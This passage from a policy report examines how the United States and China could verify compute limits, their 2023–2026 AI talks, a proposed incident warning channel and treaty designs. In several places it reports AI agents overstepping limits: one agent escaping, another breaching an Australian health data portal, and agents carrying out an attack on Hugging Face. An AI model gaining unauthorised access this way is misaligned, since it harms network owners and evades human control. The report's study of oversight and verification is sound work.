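The higher the limit on training runs, the harder it is to hide a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Reaching the lowest limit in 100 days would take about 290 H100-equivalents, and reaching the highest would take about 290,000. A single site with 290,000 would be very hard to hide from satellites, but one with 290 could easily pass for an ordinary commercial building. The lowest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose draft agreement would also require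 monitoring of much smaller groups of chips, starting at about 16 H100s.

### Unequal stocks and reciprocity

Identical rules for both countries would lead to far more monitoring in the United States than in China. Scher and Thiergart describe an extreme case in a scenario where an American company has developed an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will soon produce something far more capable, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments sign a mostly one-way agreement that lets China check that American development is moving slowly. China has so little compute that most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

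The scenario, which Scher and Thiergart set in early 2026, is an illustration rather than a forecast. No such agreement followed, but the scenario's division of chips is close to the actual one, and a simple calculation shows how the burden would be shared.

Suppose that 100,000 H100s disappear from each country's registered stock, and inspectors check registered chips at random. If a fraction *f* is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is

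1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The world has AI computing power equivalent to 22 million H100 chips. The United States has 72% of it, or about 16 million H100-equivalents, and China has 10%, or about 2.2 million. If all of these were H100s and about 100,000 were missing from one country, that would be 0.63% of the American chips or 4.5% of the Chinese ones. To have a 95% chance of noticing, inspectors would have to check a random sample of about 470 chips in the United States or 65 in China. Checking so few chips would take little work. The main difficulty would be giving foreign inspectors access to whichever sites the sample includes.

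Checking workloads has a similar problem. A banned run on 29,000 H100-equivalents would use about 36% of Huawei's Horinger data centre but only 2.4% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 64% of the work at Horinger and almost 98% at Colossus 2. The largest American sites would therefore need the most precise checks, and many of them hold the secrets that American developers most want to keep from China.

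The two governments would also want to know different things. The location and ownership of most American chips are fairly well known, so Beijing would mainly want to see what they are used for. Washington would first have to find out how many chips China has, and would want access to Chinese factories, import records and suspected sites. The governments could trade these different kinds of access, but both would have to reveal information they now protect. Washington would have to share information about its best models, and Beijing about its smuggled chips and the true capacity of its factories.

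China could argue that heavier monitoring in the United States is fair because the most capable models are there. The United States could reply that it should not have to reveal more just because it has more chips. If an agreement required the same number of inspections in each country, a much larger share of American compute would go unchecked, even though the terms would look fair.

### Where monitoring compute falls short

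Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its compute limit to cover equally dangerous models. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 29,000 H100-equivalents to train today will take fewer than 10,000 in about a year. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, it will reach that level in about seven months. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find.

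Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring cannot permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They would use it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before others catch up. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production, but they would have to give up other uses of the chips.

Training a model on computers that are far apart makes site inspections less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, inspectors will have to monitor many more small sites. Ansari also cites a more basic objection, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would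 require unrealistic control over computers in general.

Some important research needs very little compute. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need more compute to learn which are worth using.

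To restrict the research itself, governments would have to monitor people. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. He suggests interviews, automated reviews of code and full-time auditors inside companies, like the inspectors that American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would work less well if AI took over most of the research, because AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people.

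### Commitments that need less checking

Promises to pause or not to train above a limit are the hardest to check, because a country can break either one at a single hidden site. To trust either promise, a government needs good answers to all four of Baker and colleagues' questions.

A promise to test every model before release is easier to check. Inspectors need to confirm that the developer tested the model and that it meets the agreed standard, but do not have to find every chip in the country. China would be easier to monitor than the United States because many of its best models are open-weight, and CAISI has already tested several of them without Beijing's help. Chinese experts would need an American developer's cooperation to test a closed model as thoroughly. Neither side would learn much about models that developers use only internally, such as the research model behind most of the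 agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Incident warnings need no verification. If Washington warns Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped, Beijing can protect its networks without inspecting any American data centre. Some incidents will go unreported, but the warnings are still useful as long as neither government treats silence as proof that nothing has happened.

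## What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have so far made only commitments that require little or no verification. Since November 2023 they have agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They announced these commitments in separate statements instead of signing a treaty, so they are not legally binding. None of the commitments limits a country's compute or the models its developers may train.

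### San Francisco, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. They set no date or agenda, and officials took six months to arrange a meeting.

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting. Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's North America department, chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Each side described the risks it saw in AI and its own rules for it. China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The talks produced no new commitment, and there was no second round.

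The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argues in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration partly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without agencies that had technical skill and authority over frontier models. Better staffing might have helped, but probably not enough, since the incoming Trump team showed little interest in continuing.

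On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words, which makes it the clearest one so far. It covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still analyse radar data or recommend a launch. The leaders set up no inspections, and each government would struggle to prove from outside that the other was keeping its word. They could agree anyway because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by making the promise.

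### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the talks. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn.

Beijing listed a new AI dialogue among the formal outcomes, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society centre published its analysis. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reprinted from Forbes. Such a protocol would go further than a dialogue because each government would have to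 require its companies to act. The two governments' September announcements covered only a dialogue and a warning channel.

### Washington, September 2026

Officials held the first session of the new dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN.

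On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

Each government published its own text after the summit. The White House version appears in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese version appears in *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

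| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |

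The two texts agree on substance and differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua did not use the term in its report. Two months later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still called the talks the China-US AI dialogue.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the channel probably covers today's models under both texts. Either government could still use the difference in names as an excuse for not reporting an incident involving an ordinary model.

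CBS News reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They did not explain which AI incidents would call for a warning or what a warning should contain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* later described the commitment more cautiously, as an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism. In mid-November, the governments had decided to build the channel, but it was not yet working.

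### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. According to Xinhua's account, which Global Times (2026) carried, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI.

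The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) has the fullest version of his remarks. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

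Bessent attended the meeting, so he would know what the presidents said. But his account alone does not show that Beijing considers itself bound. In Lima, by contrast, both governments put the commitment in writing.

His wording also leaves the scope open. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but "major military actions" might not. "Involved" is also weak, because it would describe a commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

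Both militaries have plans that could conflict with a strict version of the promise. Liao says China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Frudd reports that in September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

Trump's remarks leave it largely unclear what the two sides agreed. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. But according to VOA, he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules. Neither government has published any joint rules.

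### The November session and the Miami summit

Officials had planned to work out the details of the September promises at the next session of the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted a person on the Chinese negotiating side who said time had been too short in September. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account listed what China wanted to discuss: a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. Of these, only incident reporting was also among the aims Bessent set out in November.

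UDN reports that the two sides set the session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. A Caixin commentary on 24 November still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the session took place.

Trump and Xi may have another chance to settle the matter at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump said Xi would attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. US officials had planned for this since at least the summer, when they cut back the G20 agenda and presented the summit as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). The presidents will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, since the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

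Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that meetings between the presidents become valuable when officials can handle disputes without the presidents' involvement. For AI, the first test is whether officials can make the incident channel work.

### How an incident channel would work

A useful warning has to pass through several hands:

1. A company finds out that its model has caused or may cause serious harm, and tells its own government.
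2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
3. A designated office sends the warning to its counterpart within an agreed time.
4. The receiving office alerts whoever runs the threatened networks.

Incident reporting would have to start within each country because companies run the models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. American rules are patchy. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will give them about 72 hours to do so. Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to the GCSP article.

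The article proposes a common standard of 72 hours for companies to report incidents to their own authorities. The two governments would need a separate deadline for warning each other. If they allowed themselves another 24 hours, a warning could arrive up to four days after a company learned of an incident, which is slow for a cyberattack that may be over in hours.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. Under these deadlines, a warning could have gone out as late as 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. If the deadline had run from OpenAI's first internal alarm on 27 June, the warning would have been due by 1 July, before the attack began. But a rule that counted every such alarm would produce many needless reports. A reasonable compromise would be a short preliminary notice that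 the company can later withdraw.

The governments also need a threshold for alerts, and analysts disagree about where it should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a hospital's network without disrupting anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would give defenders more time, but the governments may find Chan's easier to accept because it would produce fewer alerts and reveal less.

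Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the country the agent came from can use the channel to warn the other. A government would not announce an attack it had ordered, but the victim could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate. Both governments could also share what they know about criminals or terrorists.

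Each government would have to name a contact who understands the subject and can answer at any hour. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

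Protecting secrets may be the hardest part, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on it. The side receiving a warning mainly needs to know which systems are at risk, when the activity began, whether it is continuing and how to recognise it, so the warning need not include anything about how a model works. Some of this information is still sensitive. If an agent broke in through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw would let the other country's hackers exploit it until someone fixed it. A government could name the threatened systems first and describe the flaw once a fix was available.

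Yuyuan Tantian also wants the rules to set consequences for a country that fails to report. Penalties would strengthen the promise to report, but a government that hears about an incident late might stay silent rather than admit the delay and be penalized. Washington and Beijing would probably learn more from a channel that accepted late reports without penalty.

### What the Cold War agreements add

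People often compare the proposed channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum with a technical annex that specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The hotline, popularly known as the "red telephone", carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave the leaders time to think and reduced mistakes in translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

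The memorandum reserved the hotline for emergencies without defining them, because the leaders could decide when to use it. This works for a war scare, which they will know about anyway, but less well for AI incidents. The first person to notice a runaway AI agent is likely to be an engineer at a private company, and without a reporting rule a president may never hear of it.

A closer model for the AI channel is the nuclear accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and raise the risk of war. The threshold was narrow and the duty explicit. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it safe. A similar agreement on AI would require a country to stop its AI agent as well as report the incident.

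The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved near each other but did not limit the size of either fleet. The ships had been shadowing each other at close range, and several had collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, use common signals, refrain from mock attacks on each other's ships and give advance notice of dangerous exercises. Officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement lasted through the worst tensions of the early 1980s.

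Its yearly review would be the easiest part to copy. American and Chinese experts could meet regularly to discuss past incidents, including those too minor for an urgent warning, and adjust the threshold for warnings as they learned. Rules of behaviour are harder to copy. A ship's captain can see how close another ship is, but a network operator may not know that an intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose it is.

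The United States and China already have a similar arrangement at sea. Their militaries met in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of the month.

These channels have failed when relations were bad. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi included a hotline for cybercrime cases, but the related talks lapsed during Trump's first term. Beijing has tended to cut off contact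 in protest, but a crisis channel has to stay open during disputes. The governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff send routine test messages and warnings without asking for political approval each time.

### Which agencies could act as counterparts

Under the Cold War agreements, each side had an obvious office to deal with the other. The 1972 agreement, for example, connected two navies that did the same job. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable agency for AI. The Asia Society centre describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know how to test frontier models seldom have the power to act on the results.

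| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; national laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Controlling releases | No agency with general licensing power | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Negotiating abroad | Treasury; State Department | Commerce and Foreign Ministries |

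CAISI has the most expertise in the US government, but its agreements with AI companies are voluntary and its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for deciding which models have dangerous cyber abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Security agencies lead this process, which is also voluntary.

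The National Security Agency (NSA) knows a lot about cyberattacks but also carries them out, which makes it an awkward partner for Beijing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models with the national laboratories since April 2024. The Asia Society centre thinks nuclear and biological risks could be a better early subject than cyberattacks, because neither country wants knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons to spread and both are wary of discussing their hacking abilities. But the incident channel will have to deal with cyberattacks from the start.

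China's closest counterpart to CAISI is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of research institutes, some of which test models, though the network itself does not. The Cyberspace Administration requires developers to register their AI services and submit to security assessments, but it focuses mainly on online content. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the regulators, the security services or the army.

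Bessent and He, who also run the trade talks, lead the dialogue for now. Both have the authority to negotiate for their presidents, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But the Treasury has few staff working on AI and little experience with it, and combining the two sets of talks ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips. If Beijing broke off trade talks in protest at new export controls, the AI dialogue could stop too.

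A separate pair of agencies could run the incident channel. The best fit may be the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre for computer networks, which helped write the country's AI safety framework. Both already work on network security, and they could pass on a warning about a particular attack without evaluating a whole model. They would still need AI specialists to interpret the reports, and a quick way to reach national leaders if an incident affected military systems.

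## Which other states and companies an agreement would need

So far, the commitments between the United States and China cover only the two governments. A stricter agreement would also depend on the companies that own the chips and build the models, and on states that supply the chip industry, host data centres or could develop dangerous models themselves. Three questions help identify which of them are needed: whether a company or state can cause the harm, whether it can block or enforce an agreement, and whether it would suffer the harm.

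| Candidate | Can it cause the harm? | Can it block or enforce an agreement? | Would it bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | Yes | Yes, they control testing and release | Only a small part |
| Large cloud companies | Indirectly, through customers | Yes, they can cut off computing power | Only a small part |
| Taiwan | Unlikely soon | Yes, it makes most advanced AI chips | Yes |
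| Netherlands and Japan | Unlikely soon | Yes, they supply chipmaking machines and materials | Yes |
| South Korea | Possibly within a few years | Yes, it makes most high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| Gulf states and Malaysia | Indirectly, through tenants | Partly, they can admit or refuse inspectors | Yes |
| European Union | Possibly within a few years | Partly, through access to its market | Yes |
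| Russia | Yes, in a nuclear crisis | Yes, for nuclear risks | Yes |
| States with little compute | Mainly through attackers who use open-weight models | Rarely on their own | Yes |

Every state would bear the harm, so the third question does not help identify which states could make an agreement work. It matters more for deciding who can fairly claim a say.

### Companies

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

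The companies that own the most chips don't always build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed and estimates that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, most of them rented. OpenAI's share of the world total depends on how many of the chips sold by then were already running. It had 11% of about 16 million H100-equivalents in use if installation takes three months, or 14% of 12 million if it takes six.

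Anthropic probably had just over 1 million H100-equivalents, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. The five developers with the most compute, including the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and other work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

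An agreement would need both AI developers and cloud companies. Developers know what they are training and can test a model before release, while cloud companies know who rents their largest clusters and can cut a customer off. On the American side, the five hyperscalers plus OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX make only eight companies. For a regulator, this small number is the most useful result of concentration, and it would help even if China did not take part.

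Companies cannot be the only parties, though, because they would bear little of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a company would gain 10 from releasing a model, and a disaster would do 1,000 in harm, of which the company would bear only 20. The company would profit on average as long as the risk of disaster was below 50%. If the benefit to the world was also 10, the release would be worthwhile for the world only if the risk was below 1%.

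Concentration among developers could increase quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Governments would then have fewer companies to supervise, but each would be harder to replace or punish.

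### States that control steps in chipmaking

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in a few countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading American chip designs. Because every step is necessary, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could each in principle halt production.

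Such a halt would affect future compute much more than present compute. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing about 2.6-fold a year, a country that had kept up and then lost all new supply would have

1 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 38% after one year, and 1 ÷ 2.6² ≈ 15% after two

of the compute it would otherwise have had. It could still train and run models on the chips it already owned. Supplier states can therefore slow a violator down, but they cannot stop a training run that is under way.

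Which supplier an agreement needs depends on its purpose. To count new American-designed chips, inspectors would mainly need access to TSMC. To keep other countries from building their own advanced chip factories, the United States and China would need the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines.

Washington can get these states to join an agreement more easily than Beijing can. American export rules already cover foreign chipmaking machines that contain an American chip, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security. Beijing might reasonably worry that the suppliers would enforce an agreement more strictly against China than against the United States.

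Taiwan raises a further problem, because Beijing claims the island and would not accept it as a state party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests letting inspectors into TSMC's factories on terms similar to those Taiwan already accepts for its nuclear sites. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

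### Hosts of data centres and the European Union

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Of a total of about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, that is almost 6 million. Under the assumptions used earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, this would be enough for

6,000,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 200 runs

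at once. Most of these chips are busy with other work and spread over many sites, but a limit on training that applied only inside the two countries would still leave plenty of room to evade it.

The two governments could regulate part of this compute without the host countries' cooperation, because American companies own some of the chips and Chinese companies rent others. An agreement that bound those companies wherever they operated would cover a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, but inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to enter it. Host countries in the Gulf and South-East Asia have reason to cooperate as long as they need American export licences to buy more chips. They would have less reason if they could buy enough from China.

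The European Union hosts comparatively little compute, but most large developers want to sell there. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer. This threshold covers American models better than Chinese ones. By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, it includes GPT-5 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. European officials can also designate models below the threshold.

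Control over access to its market gives the EU no leverage over a model that its developer does not sell in Europe. One contributor to ChinaFile's collection of expert comments, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited weeks for an invitation to use Anthropic's Mythos. ASML may give Europe more leverage, but the Dutch government, rather than the EU, grants the company's export licences.

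### Russia and other nuclear powers

Russia has little AI compute and no leading models, so an agreement on training could start without it. An agreement on AI in nuclear crises would need Russia from the start, because a false alarm in Moscow would endanger the United States as much as one in Beijing.

The Shenzhen summit showed that the nuclear and AI talks are still largely separate. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met there and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Bessent attributed the separate understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi and did not mention Putin.

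Russia is not part of the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, and it did not join a similar promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing covers one of 36 possible pairs. The other pairs include rivals such as India and Pakistan, and Russia and each of the three Western nuclear powers, though many are not rivals.

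### States with little compute

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, stop others from training one or withhold a vital component, but AI can still harm them. For example, Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals, and a warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

These states have some influence because attackers can operate from anywhere. A criminal group can download an open-weight model and run it on rented servers in a country that has not signed any agreement. The United States and China would then need help from that country's police, even if the country has hardly any AI chips.

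### Four designs

Proposals for bringing in other states differ mainly in when they join and how much say they get.

| Design | Who decides | Who is bound | What concentration contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral core that others join | The United States and China, each with a veto | Both, then every state that joins; outsiders lose access to chips | The two can deny compute to states that stay out |
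| Treaty modelled on the NPT | Member states, with much influence for chip suppliers | All members, possibly with different duties for leaders and others | Suppliers can offer chips in return for compliance |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and participating companies | Developers in member countries, not China | The members have most of the compute and the key suppliers |
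| UN process | All 193 member states | Nobody so far | Very little; it is a reason other states want a forum |

#### A bilateral core

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed plan for an agreement centered on the United States and China. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, and the draft would stop its development for as long as necessary, potentially for decades.

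An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its members at first are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. A separate technical body tracks chips, monitors their use and proposes changes to the limits. Its director can change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either member of the council can veto any of the technical body's decisions. China would therefore have the same formal power as the United States despite having about a seventh of the compute.

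The rules would apply to all members:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the site.
- Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must move to declared sites within 120 days.
- Countries that stay out may not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If one of them works towards superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project.

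The upper limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The lower limit would affect many small developers, since 16 H100 chips at full speed reach 10²² operations in about a week.

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China more control than most proposals do, but MIRI says the two are not enough on their own. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is close to the two to four years calculated earlier for a developer with a modest budget.

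Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, because the United States and China could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure and impose sanctions on those that refuse. This seems plausible for small states that depend on American chips but less certain for India, France or Russia, and they concede in the draft that major powers will join only if it suits their interests. Broad membership also depends on the American and Chinese governments being frightened enough to act together, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

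#### A treaty on the model of the NPT

The NPT took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify how each country regulates its most advanced AI developers, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The design depends on concentration because the import ban works only if uncertified countries can't buy these chips elsewhere.

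China would have to take part as a supplier. If Huawei sold its expected 2028 output to uncertified countries, they would have enough chips for about 34 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. The design also conflicts with current American policy, because China would qualify for the chips that Washington now withholds if it regulated its developers well enough to be certified.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is good for nuclear weapons but might not be good enough for AI. About 2% of the world's states built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that a single state that built superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If the aim is only to delay the spread of hacking skills, a treaty that works for 98% of states would still be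 very useful.

Another difference is that chips permitted for civilian use become more dangerous as methods improve. A country with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could after three years train a model that would take

3.5 × 10²⁴ × 3³ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations

today. Civilian uranium does not turn into bomb material in this way, so a chip treaty would need much more frequent revision than the NPT.

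#### An allied partnership

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with AI companies, at a few well-protected sites. The partners would begin with a pilot, expand it if it worked, absorb the remaining private projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the project would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the technology to large companies or one government.

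Concentration is a reason for the partnership to leave China out. The United States alone has most of the world's compute, and its allies and partners control the main steps in chipmaking. The members could also agree more easily, since many already test models together through a network of AI safety institutes. The partnership would suit the American approach to AI, which the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes as based on private enterprise and alliances among democracies.

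But the partnership would not control Chinese models, which are only months behind American ones and are often available to download. Belfield hopes that it would be less adversarial than a national project, but Beijing would more likely see an allied monopoly on the most powerful AI as a threat, especially as the proposal leaves talks with adversaries until last. An allied partnership might therefore be a good way to make Western developers safer, but it would leave out China, and even the weak conclusion requires both countries to take part.

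#### The UN process and China's world AI body

The United Nations has built the only forum on AI in which every government has an equal seat. In 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to inform it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report's main warning is that governments need evidence to act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late.

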